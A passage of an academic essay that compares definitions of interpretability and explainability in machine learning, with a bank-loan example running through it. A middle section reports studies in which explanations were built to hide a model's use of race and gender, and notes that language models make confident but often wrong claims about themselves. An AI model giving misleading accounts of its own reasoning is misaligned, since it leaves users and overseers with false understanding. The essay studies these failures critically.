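The scope matters most for the tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish global interpretability (knowing the general patterns in a model) from local interpretability (knowing the reasons for one decision). They suggest that scientists and people looking for bias may need the global kind, and that someone who wants a particular decision justified needs the local kind. A tree that agrees with the network in 90% of cases might be useful to an auditor who wants a rough picture of how the network treats applicants,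 provided it doesn't hide the pattern the auditor is looking for. But an applicant in the other 10%, where the tree and the network disagree, gets an explanation of a decision the network did not make.

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out differences in degree. The table gives "yes" for both the tree and the scorecard, although a person who masters the scorecard will predict every decision and a person who masters the tree will get one in ten wrong. Soundness reflects this difference, but Kulesza and colleagues set no minimum, so a designer cannot use it to say whether 99% agreement would have been enough.

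A system can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others. The printout is sound and complete but leaves its reader with no understanding. The scorecard is understandable, and the cause of each decision is plain, although the bank has explained nothing. The tree is understandable but may misrepresent both the network and the cause of the rejection. However, if "explain" means getting someone to understand, then Kulesza and colleagues' principle includes understanding, and a designer who meets it will usually meet the other two definitions as well. The designer then can no longer check whether the principle is met from the model's equations alone.

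A system that meets Miller's definition but not Doshi-Velez and Kim's is the hardest to find, because someone can usually present to an observer whatever she understands. But Miller's definition applies to single decisions, which makes one easier to find. Suppose an applicant leaves the income field blank and the network, which treats a blank as zero, rejects her. She fills it in, changes nothing else, and the network approves her. She understands that rejection very well, but nobody can explain the network's other decisions.

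Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition also fits neither the "system-centred" nor the "human-centred" label neatly. It counts as human-centred because it tests whether people understand, but it rates the system. A bank could reasonably call its scorecard interpretable before any applicant had seen it, based on earlier studies of similar scorecards. Miller's phrase "can understand" also describes a capacity, but the capacity is the observer's. And although Doshi-Velez and Kim rate the system, they do not require the account of it to be accurate, as a system-centred definition would.

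### Whether a person can understand through a falsehood

How Miller's definition applies to the tree depends on whether the applicant can understand her rejection through an account that is false of the network. Theories of explanation differ on this point. According to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), realist theories require every statement in an explanation to be at least approximately true, while pragmatic theories do not.

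The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whom Páez quotes, gives an example in favour of requiring truth. Someone who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, doesn't understand why it burned down. An applicant who blames her late payments, when the network used her postcode, seems to be in the same position. Páez also reports a more general argument from the philosophy of science that if explanations need not be true, we cannot deny that discarded theories explained things, such as the theory that attributed burning to a substance called phlogiston.

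Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out a version of the argument aimed at surrogates and calls it the rationalisation objection:

1. The surrogate does not compute the same function as the original model.
2. It sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Surrogates therefore probably do not provide understanding. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding" because people falsely believe they understand the model better. Fleisher accepts the first two premises. The second is almost unavoidable, since a readable model that matched the network on every input would make the network unnecessary. Fleisher rejects the third, arguing that scientists regularly understand things through models they know to be false.

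The standard example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature (*R* is a constant). It treats molecules as if they did not interact, but in real gases they do. In *True Enough*, the philosopher Elgin (2004) calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". *True Enough* (2017), a summary of Elgin's later book of the same name, argues that they are central to scientific understanding and that scientists expect to replace them with better models, not with the truth. The ideal gas is useful because it draws attention to features it shares with real gases.

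Páez adds more familiar cases. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. An engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly speaking false, to work out why a bridge collapsed.

Fleisher applies this idea to LIME, a widely used method that builds a surrogate for a single decision. LIME makes many altered copies of the rejected application, for example with a different income or level of debt, and runs the network on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original, and reports the features with the largest weights. The network does not calculate a weighted sum, but Fleisher argues that this misrepresentation is useful in the same ways as a scientist's: it keeps the account simple, gives some features a weight of zero to show that they make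 no relevant difference, and concentrates on small changes that an applicant might be able to make.

Fleisher cites a test in which LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. LIME's surrogate model worked quite differently from the classifier, but it correctly showed what the classifier relied on.

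Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that the true parts of such a model do all the work and the false parts are only convenient. They use the same gas to show it. Physicists can drop the false assumption and write a more accurate equation:

*PV* / *NkT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + *D*/*V*³ + …

Here *N* is the number of molecules and *k* is another constant. The term with *B* accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with *C* for interactions among three, and so on. In a hot gas at low density, *V* is large and these terms almost vanish, which leaves *PV* = *NkT*, the ideal gas law again. So the accurate equation also shows that the interactions don't matter under these conditions, but using it takes more work. If the terms had been large, the false assumption would have misled everyone who used it.

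This reply matters for surrogates because the bank has no such equation for its network, so it cannot derive the tree from a fuller account and see which differences disappear. But it can run the network again, and Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes tests that rely on doing so. The strictest test requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original model for every input, and the tree fails it. Another version accepts agreement above some threshold, but Sullivan doubts that even 80% would be enough to establish a causal explanation. She also notes that users may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one.

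A third test, which Sullivan calls elimination, looks at one decision at a time. If *b* is the original model, *X* the set of features in the application and *Y* any group of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, then

*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*)

Removing the features that the tree ignored must leave the network's decision unchanged. If the tree rejected the applicant only for her late payments, the bank would remove her postcode and everything else that the tree ignored, then check whether the network still rejected her. A network usually needs a value for every input, so the bank would have to choose substitutes, which could affect the result. The test finds causes that the tree left out. To find out whether the late payments mattered, the bank would also have to change those and run the network again. Sullivan knew of no existing experimental test that captured elimination.

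Such tests also count against Páez's strongest claim, that true causal explanations of a black box's decisions are impossible in principle because the decisions depend on millions of interacting values. Nobody can trace those values, but the statement "with two late payments the network would have approved you" is true or false, and the bank can quickly check which. Páez reasonably objects that people who experiment with inputs in this way get only weak generalisations about a model, but the applicant asked about one decision.

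Most of these examples fit a middle position that Páez attributes to some philosophers, on which only the central propositions behind someone's understanding have to be true. The man with the burnt house is wrong about the central proposition, whereas the physicist is wrong only about interactions that barely affect the result. For a rejected applicant, the central proposition is what made the difference to her application. She can understand her rejection if the tree is right about that, even though the network calculated the decision differently, but not if the tree is wrong about it.

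Even defenders of surrogates would object to how the bank presented its tree. Sullivan argues that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. The applicant has no such knowledge of the tree, and the bank has told her that the reasons shown in it are the ones the network used. Páez wants surrogates to be "absolutely transparent about their limitations". Fleisher holds that someone denied a loan is owed the actual reasons for the decision, so a bank that cites low income when it relied on something else has not given her a proper explanation.

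### An experiment with misleading explanations

A surrogate can match a model far more than 90% of the time and still mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) give a short proof in *How do I fool you?*. If two features always have the same value, and the model uses one while the surrogate uses the other, the surrogate will match the model on every input but give the wrong reason for its outputs. Real features are rarely identical, but they are often correlated, so a model that uses race can behave much like one that uses postcodes.

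Lakkaraju and Bastani studied how such explanations affect people by recruiting 47 law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They asked the students which of 37 features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted past jail terms and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most often wanted. They also built three explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules that closely approximated it.

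Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
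| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The students judged the same model throughout, and the explanations matched it about equally well. Their answers depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender in the rules, and their written comments confirmed this. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did not prevent the effect.

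Each group had only about ten students, so one answer could move a result by about ten percentage points. The gap between 70% and 88% may therefore be due to chance, although the gap between either figure and 9.1% is too large to dismiss. The experiment measured trust, and the students did not have to predict the model's decisions or say what caused them, so it does not directly test understanding in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense or Miller's. But the third explanation is clearly unsound in Kulesza and colleagues' sense, and someone who applied its rules would have done very well in forward simulation.

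Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a program that let them explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that such a program is a remedy, but the result fits the idea that a misleading explanation is most convincing when it is the only one available.

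This early study used explanations designed to deceive. Sullivan reports that in 2020 Slack and colleagues went further, getting LIME and a similar method, SHAP, to produce explanations that hid the feature most important to the model's decision. More recent work suggests that explanations can also mislead unintentionally. In Hong and Roth's 2026 experiment, GPT-4's explanations raised volunteers' confidence far more than their accuracy, and the language models in *Would this change your answer?*, also from 2026, made confident claims about themselves that were often wrong. Unlike the bail model, these language models had no short list of rules that a reader could check the explanation against.

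## Whether explainability and interpretability are two properties

Kulesza and colleagues defined explainability, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability, as did Miller. If the words name different properties, the first definition may not compete with the other two. Miller avoids the problem by treating the words as synonyms, but many authors reject this. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, list six works that equate the words and eight that separate them. That count is doubtful, because they place Lipton among the eight after citing the same paper earlier as one that uses the words interchangeably. Authors who separate the words also disagree about what the difference is.

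### Built in or added later

Lipton uses "interpretability" for the whole subject and divides it into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency comes in three forms. The strictest is the test described earlier, in which a person works through the entire model. The second, which Lipton calls decomposability, requires every input, weight and calculation to have a plain meaning. The third concerns the training algorithm, as when mathematicians can prove that it always reaches the same solution.

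A model can have one form without the others. Training a linear model is well understood, but the model often needs heavily engineered features to match a neural network's accuracy, and then nobody can put its weights into plain words. Even a readable weight can be misleading, since in a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

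Lipton's best argument for the division is that people have none of the three forms of transparency, yet some authors call them interpretable because they can give reasons for what they do. Anyone who demands transparency from a machine but accepts reasons from a person applies two different standards. Lipton also mentions university admissions, where citing "leadership" as a reason can disguise racial discrimination.

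Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar distinction but uses a separate term for each side. In interpretable machine learning, designers restrict the form of the model so that people can use it directly. In explainable machine learning, they train a black box and then a second model to explain it. Rudin argues that only interpretable models should be used for high-stakes decisions, because "explanations must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary.

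This argument applies to surrogates, which are what Rudin means by explanations, but not to a true statement about part of a model, such as "with two late payments the network would have approved you". In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, Rudin has shown that a short explanation of a black box can't be both sound and complete, but it could still be sound. Rudin separately criticizes incomplete explanations, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a classifier's output. In one example, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

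Rudin's main example of the harm is COMPAS, a proprietary American model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and not on race itself. Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which implies that much of explainable machine learning doesn't produce explanations.

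In a later survey, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, write interpretability into the training itself. The algorithm looks for the model *f* that minimises

average error(*f*) + *C* × penalty(*f*)

The penalty measures how hard the model is to interpret, and *C* sets how much that matters. Suppose a bank compares two decision trees and uses the number of questions as the penalty. One tree has 5 questions and is wrong 12% of the time, and the other has 20 questions and is wrong 10% of the time. If *C* is 0.01, the error rate plus *C* times the penalty is 0.17 for the short tree and 0.30 for the long one, so the bank chooses the short tree. If *C* is 0.001, the totals are 0.125 and 0.120, so it chooses the long tree. The penalty is a functionally-grounded measure in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, so it still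 needs support from studies with people.

Kulesza and colleagues had given much the same advice in 2015, but used the term "explainability". Rudin would probably consider their email sorter interpretable, although they built it to demonstrate explainability.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, criticise the "interchangeable misuse" of interpretability and explainability. They define interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one, covering anything the model does to clarify its internal functions. The active definition suits MYCIN, which printed its rules when a doctor typed WHY, better than it suits a neural network analysed with LIME, which does nothing itself to clarify how it works.

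Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not keep to this distinction, and they describe the difference in several ways. The glossary that immediately follows defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", which sounds active. It describes explainability in terms of an interface that is both accurate and comprehensible. A page or so later, they link explainability to post hoc techniques and say that interpretability comes from a model's design, which is close to Rudin's contrast. They also offer a definition that names the audience.

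### Accurate or understood

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) judge an explanation by its interpretability, meaning that a person can follow it, and its completeness, meaning that it describes the system's operation accurately. Explainability requires both, so they hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, while interpretable models may not be explainable. This distinction does not depend on when someone adds the explanation.

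Gilpin and colleagues define "completeness" more broadly than Kulesza and colleagues, who use it only for how much of the system an explanation covers. Under both definitions, a printout of every parameter and operation would be complete. Gilpin and colleagues use ResNet, an image classifier, to show why such an explanation would be hard to follow: it has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on each picture. They don't expect one explanation to be both perfectly complete and easy to follow. Instead, they recommend methods that can produce simpler or fuller descriptions, and want researchers to judge a method across that range.

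The weak point in Gilpin and colleagues' account is how they measure completeness. They call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. By this measure, the explanations that hid the use of race and gender in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment were almost complete, because they nearly always agreed with the model. Gilpin and colleagues would condemn these explanations, since they call it unethical to design an explanation to hide undesirable attributes, but they could not have identified the problem by measuring completeness this way.

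Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, treat explainability as a property of the system and interpretability as a property of an agent, usually a person. Explainability is the degree to which the system can clarify the causes of its outputs. Interpretability is the degree to which the agent takes in and can use information, including explanations and what the paper calls transparency, which covers the system's inner workings and training data.

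They want the distinction because the people involved with a system need different things from it. In their loan example, the applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that someone who understood the system well could game it. A past borrower whose records helped train the model never sees its decisions, so explanations of those decisions don't help that borrower, who can learn only from the system's transparency.

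Tomsett and colleagues' proposal comes closest of these to the division between system-centred and human-centred definitions. Their definition of explainability resembles Kulesza and colleagues', and their definition of interpretability resembles Miller's. But Sokol and Flach give explainability a human-centred definition, "insights that lead to understanding".

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, deny that neural networks lack explanations in the first place. They take four established accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and argue that all four apply to networks. On the oldest, someone explains an event by deducing it from laws and observed facts. Suppose that an output *x* follows from a law *L* and some evidence *E*. Now replace *L* with a long list of smaller laws that together imply it:

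*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ and *E*, therefore *x*

The deduction is more tedious but just as valid, so it is still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity never makes anything less explainable. It can only make the explanation harder to understand, and the difficulty depends on the person.

Erasmus and colleagues describe interpretation as something people do to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. They imagine a program that classifies breast tissue and an explanation that refers to a variable *v*. Someone finds out that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on an X-ray, and substitutes those words throughout. The program hasn't changed, but a doctor can now follow the explanation. Restricting an explanation to one patient, or replacing it with a simpler approximation, is also interpretation. They criticise Miller for equating interpretability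 with explainability, because doing so hides this step.

Erasmus and colleagues also reject Páez's claim that traditional explanations of black boxes are impossible. Neither side thinks that a doctor would understand a network by reading its weights, but they disagree about whether a full account that nobody understands counts as an explanation. If it does, every network is explainable, and the word "explainable" no longer distinguishes a network from a scorecard. Erasmus and colleagues accept this. They think people who ask for explainable AI already have explanations and are asking for ones they can understand.

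### Structure or meaning

A third distinction is between what a model computes and what its contents mean. Sokol and Flach report a version by Montavon and colleagues, who define interpretability as mapping an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, onto something a person can comprehend, and explainability as identifying the factors that contributed to a particular decision. For a program that detects tumours, an interpretation might show what the program treats as a typical malignant tumour, and an explanation might mark the areas of one scan that led the program to label it malignant.

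*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a June 2026 review by Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, assigns the words almost the other way round. In the review, interpretability concerns a model's structure and how it reaches its output. Explainability concerns the model's scientific content, meaning whether people can connect what they have found in the model to existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable in this sense whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or is set to 1, because the law's form is the same.

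They illustrate the difference with a program that searches for formulas and extracts this one from data on gravity:

*V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r* + *α*/*r*³

The first term is Newton's, and the second is just as easy to read, so the whole formula is interpretable. But Newton would have known no physics that explained the second term, and would have had to decide whether the program had made a mistake or his theory was incomplete. A physicist today could relate the term to general relativity, which produces one of this form, so the formula became explainable when physics changed.

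Gambhir and colleagues say that explainable but uninterpretable models generally don't exist, because people have to identify something in a model before they can connect it to what they know. They also write that explainability is crucial for one kind of precision measurement, but interpretability is not. These statements are compatible only if interpretability comes in degrees. For example, some predictions about the strong nuclear force involve nearly impossible integrals, yet physicists can still recognise how the results should scale, and this partial interpretation is enough to connect the predictions to the theory.

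The contrast with Tomsett and colleagues is especially confusing for a reader who knows only one of the papers. When Newton and the modern physicist look at the same formula, the physicist gets more out of it. For Tomsett and colleagues that is a difference in interpretability, because it concerns what an agent can gain and use, but for Gambhir and colleagues it is a difference in explainability, because it depends on knowledge of the field. Gambhir and colleagues place how a model reaches its output under interpretability, while Tomsett and colleagues place the system's account of the causes of its outputs under explainability.

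Gambhir and colleagues take their definitions from a 2022 paper on dark matter and leave open whether they are good ones. They say the definitions match common usage in AI, but this is doubtful. In *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (2019), Murdoch, Singh and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in a field, which is close to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability. Murdoch and colleagues also require an interpretation to have descriptive accuracy (it captures what the model learned) and relevancy (it gives a particular audience some insight), so their one term also covers the contrast between accuracy and understanding.

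### The same word on both sides

Each side of the three contrasts has gone by both names, at least roughly:

| What the author has in mind | Called interpretability by | Called explainability by |
|---|---|---|
| A model that people can read directly | Rudin | Kulesza and colleagues, in their advice on choosing a model |
| An account added after training | Lipton, as "post hoc interpretability" | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
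| An accurate account of the system | Murdoch and colleagues, as one requirement | Kulesza and colleagues |
| A person's understanding | Tomsett and colleagues | Sokol and Flach |
| How the model produces its outputs | Gambhir and colleagues | Montavon and colleagues, for single decisions |
| What the model's contents mean | Montavon and colleagues | Gambhir and colleagues |

The bank explains its neural network with a decision tree that agrees with it on 90% of applications. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could call the network explainable but not interpretable. Gilpin and colleagues would call the tree interpretable but too inaccurate to make the network fully explainable. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the network was explainable before anyone built the tree, and that the tree is an interpretation. All three groups could still agree that the network is unreadable, that the tree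 is readable, and that the two give different decisions for one applicant in ten.

The three contrasts also don't reduce to one. Gambhir and colleagues allow both of their properties to be either built in or added later, and Murdoch and colleagues assess accuracy and relevance for both kinds of method. The explanation built into a decision tree with five thousand questions is perfectly accurate, but nobody can take it in as a whole. The two words therefore reflect real differences, but too many for one pair of words to cover.

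### Whether to fix the vocabulary

The obvious remedy is to agree on definitions. Rudin, Chen and colleagues argue that papers that confuse explainability with interpretability obscure their own arguments and fail to say when each is useful. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is more critical, arguing that vague terms allow defenders of the field to stay "strategically flexible" when critics challenge them. Researchers and practitioners also seem to want common definitions. Most of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) thought such definitions were important, but seven considered the two words interchangeable, so it is unclear which definitions they would all accept.

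Agreement on definitions is easier within one profession. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) defines seven terms for researchers who apply AI to pathology, largely following Lipton on the difference between interpretability and explainability. It argues that the distinctions matter when researchers document evidence that a model works, compare methods across studies, or answer a reviewer who asks what a claim about a model means. These are good reasons for people who do similar work and face the same reviewers.

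Graziani and colleagues tried to create a shared vocabulary for eight fields, including law, sociology and machine learning. They invited 18 experts to an online meeting in April 2021. One obstacle was that "transparent" means different things in different fields, which they illustrate with the example of a car. An engineer would think of the pistons and how they drive the engine, while a legislator would think of whether the driver knows how to start, stop and steer.

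Graziani and colleagues borrow their general definition from mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another while keeping every theorem valid. They propose that an AI system is interpretable if people can translate its workings and outcomes into understandable language "without affecting the validity of the system". This would require both accuracy and understanding, but they relax it to admit approximations that preserve validity "as much as possible". They don't say how much is enough, so we can't tell from the definition whether the bank's tree qualifies. Their glossary adds separate meanings for particular fields. In sociology, interpretability must establish a relationship of trust between human and machine, which neither accuracy nor understanding guarantees. The glossary defines "explainability" as a branch of research rather than a property. They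 say that they don't want to impose one taxonomy over another, and their definitions are more useful for translating between fields than as a standard.

Some authors think a single definition is impossible or unhelpful. Rudin holds that interpretability depends too much on the field for a single definition, since a model with few features may suit a table of medical records but not a photograph. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms to avoid excluding work that uses different terminology. This is sensible for a literature search but would be a poor policy for reporting results.

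*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes the philosopher Krishnan's argument that a focus on interpretability mistakes "one possible solution" for "the problem itself". For example, a bank can check whether it approves fewer women than men with similar finances by comparing approval rates, without understanding its model. Erasmus and colleagues find the argument compelling but reply that it is no reason to stop defining "interpretability" while people keep confusing it with other terms. Both points can be right, since the bank may not need interpretability to measure the gap, but if it claims that its model is interpretable, customers are entitled to know what that means.

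Researchers do not yet share a general vocabulary. The physicists published their definitions in June. In July, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defined explainability as the ability to give a reason for a specific output after the fact, without mentioning scientific knowledge. In October, Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still described the terminology as inconsistent.

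Lipton's more practical advice, from 2016, is that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should choose a specific definition, then either demonstrate transparency directly or show that a post hoc explanation achieves a stated objective. The bank could report that its tree agrees with the network on 90% of applications, and separately report how many applicants could use the tree to predict a decision. Readers could then compare its results with another lender's, even if the two lenders used different terms for them.

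The July paper shows why the second half of that advice matters. It defines both words clearly, and its system produces a justification at each intermediate step, but it states that it did not evaluate the quality of those justifications. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether the justifications are any good.

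## Definitions that name the audience and the context

A formula can be clear to the engineer who built a bank's model and useless to an applicant the model rejected, so we can't say whether the model is explainable without saying to whom. Several researchers have therefore defined explainability as a relation between a system, an explanation and a particular audience in particular circumstances. Such a definition could also reconcile the two sides of the debate, because it can require explanations to be accurate as well as understandable. The early versions required only that the audience understand the explanation.

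### Explaining a coffee machine

Requirements engineers work out what a piece of software has to do before anyone builds it. They treat explainability as a quality of the whole system, like security, and they need a definition precise enough for developers to work to. Köhl and colleagues wrote one with a variable for each thing the answer could depend on. As Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) restate it in *In Terms of Explainability*, it has two parts:

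1. Information *E* is an explanation of a subject *X*, with respect to an aspect *Y*, if processing it in a context *C* makes any representative *R* of a target group *G* understand that aspect of *X*.
2. A system is explainable, for that group and in that context, if some means *M* can produce such an explanation.

A representative is someone with the background knowledge and mental capacity typical of the group. Leue and colleagues use the example of a smart coffee machine that residents can also control through an app. Bob enters an order at the machine, tries several times and gives up. Later the app notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. The variables could take these values:

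| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | What someone wants explained | Bob's failed order |
| *Y* | The aspect in question | Why it failed |
| *E* | The explanation | The notification about cleaning |
| *M* | The means of producing it | The app |
| *G* | The target group | Consumers |
| *R* | A representative of the group | Bob |
| *C* | The context | At home, some time after the attempt |

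A maintenance worker who wants to know why the cleaning took so long would learn nothing from this notification. That doesn't contradict the claim that the machine is explainable to consumers, because she belongs to a different group and is asking about something else. Naming the group also settles the case of the bank's formula, which Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase "to a human" left open. Köhl and colleagues' definition requires the bank to name a group. If it names applicants, *any* representative of that group has to understand the explanation, so one unusually mathematical applicant is not enough.

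Chazette and colleagues simplified the definition by merging the subject and the aspect and replacing the target group with an "addressee". They also required an explanation only to contribute to people's understanding, whereas Köhl and colleagues required it to make people understand. The weaker verb fits the way people explain things, which usually takes several exchanges. If Bob goes on to ask how long the cleaning lasts, the notification might not have counted as an explanation under the older wording. But "contributes" sets no minimum, so even a display that reads "not ready" could qualify.

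Leue and colleagues take the target group from Köhl, the weaker verb from Chazette, and a goal, such as the consumer's trust or satisfaction, from earlier work by Schwammberger and others. They also separate the system that explains from the system to be explained, and give each its own context. In Bob's case, the app explains the coffee machine. If the machine had displayed the message itself, it would be "self-explainable".

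### Adding correctness

Suppose the app had falsely told Bob that the machine was out of beans. The definition so far doesn't clearly rule this out as an explanation, because philosophers dispute whether a false message can contribute to understanding. Leue and colleagues close this gap at the end of their paper by redefining an explanation as "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to a representative's understanding. The revised definition combines a system-centred test of correctness with a human-centred test of understanding.

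Leue and colleagues argue for the change mainly by imagining an emergency driver who is approaching a junction he can't see clearly. He asks a traffic management system how to get through quickly and safely, and it sends a route with live pictures so that he can check it. The driver needs the information to be right, so the example shows why people want correct explanations, but it doesn't show that incorrect ones aren't explanations. Leue and colleagues more or less concede this. They call explanations based on false information undesirable, and say that the conditions they are adding are not strictly necessary for explanations.

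"Provably correct" is also stricter than "true", because the explanation must be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context. An engineer could write such a model for a coffee machine with a handful of states, though Leue and colleagues admit that models of the context always idealise to some extent. The condition still gives sensible results for the bank's neural network. The decision tree that agrees with the network on 90% of applications fails, because nobody can deduce the network's reasons from it. The statement "with two late payments the network would have approved you" passes if it is true, since the bank can prove it by running the network again.

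The condition on understanding is looser. Leue and colleagues note that researchers have no uniform definition of understanding. They adopt one from Speith and colleagues, under which a person understands something if they have one or more of a range of abilities, from recognising content to being able to design it. Taken literally, this definition would count someone who can only recognise content as understanding it. Köhl's variables specify who has to understand, but a developer would still have to decide how well that person must understand.

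### What the audience already knows

In *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) argue that there are different types of intelligibility for different individuals and uses, not a single kind. If so, what counts as success depends on the audience, and a high score with one audience doesn't establish success with another. In Sokol and Flach's examples, medical staff may want a diagnosis explained in terms of test results, while a patient may want it in terms of symptoms, and an explanation that helps an engineer debug a model looks different from one that justifies refusing a loan.

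Sokol and Flach defined explainability as insights that lead to understanding, and they also describe how the understanding comes about:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background knowledge)

This formula describes a process rather than a calculation, and the bar means "given". Someone reasons about transparent information from the model, given what the audience already knows. A linear model with a reasonable number of features is transparent, but its weights explain nothing to a reader unless they know what a coefficient means and how correlated features affect it.

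A decision tree can be transparent without being explainable. A small tree is both, for readers who know how to follow its branches and what its features mean. A larger tree is just as transparent, but people can no longer reason about its structure. Sokol and Flach propose having an algorithm do that reasoning. It could search the tree for a similar case that ends in a neighbouring leaf with a different prediction, and report only the differences between the two cases. This would make individual decisions explainable even in a tree with five thousand questions, without changing the tree.

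Even a small decision tree can mislead people without technical training. Sokol and Flach cite work by Bell and colleagues, who found that such people took the feature at the top of the tree to be the most important one. To catch errors like this, Sokol and Flach suggest having a program test readers on what it has just explained, as schools test students, instead of asking them whether the explanation was clear.

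Researchers have been slow to put any of this into their definitions. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles reporting user studies, found in searches up to January 2024. They collected the articles' definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "explainable AI", and sorted the common keywords by whether they answered where, why, to whom, what or how. The only keywords under "to whom" were "user" and "human". Their table seems to leave out words that occurred only once, so at most a few definitions may have named a more specific audience.

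The studies themselves were often no more precise. Of the 121 that the articles reported, 34 described the participants' knowledge of AI and 57 described their knowledge of the system's subject area. Where this information is missing, readers can only guess at the target group in Köhl's definition or the background knowledge in Sokol and Flach's.

Zhang and colleagues also counted what the studies measured. Of 126 measurements, 14 were of accuracy or fidelity and 10 were of understandability. They class the accuracy measures as subjective, meaning that participants judged the accuracy, for example by rating whether an explanation described the actual fault in a machine. In Kulesza and colleagues' music study, people given unsound explanations sensed that something was wrong but could not tell what. Such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, even when the raters belong to the intended audience.

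### The relation as an equation

The most exact version of the relational idea is the equation that Barbiero and colleagues proposed in 2025:

*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*))

Under the condition that Barbiero and colleagues call inference equivariance, running the model *m* on an input *x* and translating its output must give the same answer as translating *x* and letting the user, *h*, work it out.

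They illustrate it with a model that judges whether a digit is even. The digits are all zeros or ones, and the model receives two numbers for each. Someone translates the first number as "one" (is the digit a one?), the second as "red" and the output as "even". Take the input (0, 0). The model outputs 1, which translates as "even". By the other route, the input translates as "not a one, not red", so the user concludes that the digit is a zero and therefore even. The routes agree, as they do for the other inputs that Barbiero and colleagues list:

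| Input | Translation | User's answer | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Not a one, red | Even | 1 (even) |
| (0, 0) | Not a one, not red | Even | 1 (even) |
| (1, 0) | A one, not red | Not even | 0 (not even) |
| (1, 1) | A one, red | Not even | Not listed |

Their table is missing its last row. A model that outputs "even" for anything that is either a zero or red would agree with the user on the first three inputs but get the fourth, the red one, wrong. Nobody could discover this error without trying that fourth combination.

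Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so *D* features produce 2^*D*. Twenty features give about a million combinations. A computer making a billion checks a second would need about 40 trillion years to check every image on a 10-by-10 grid of yes-or-no pixels, and the user would also have to supply an answer for each image.

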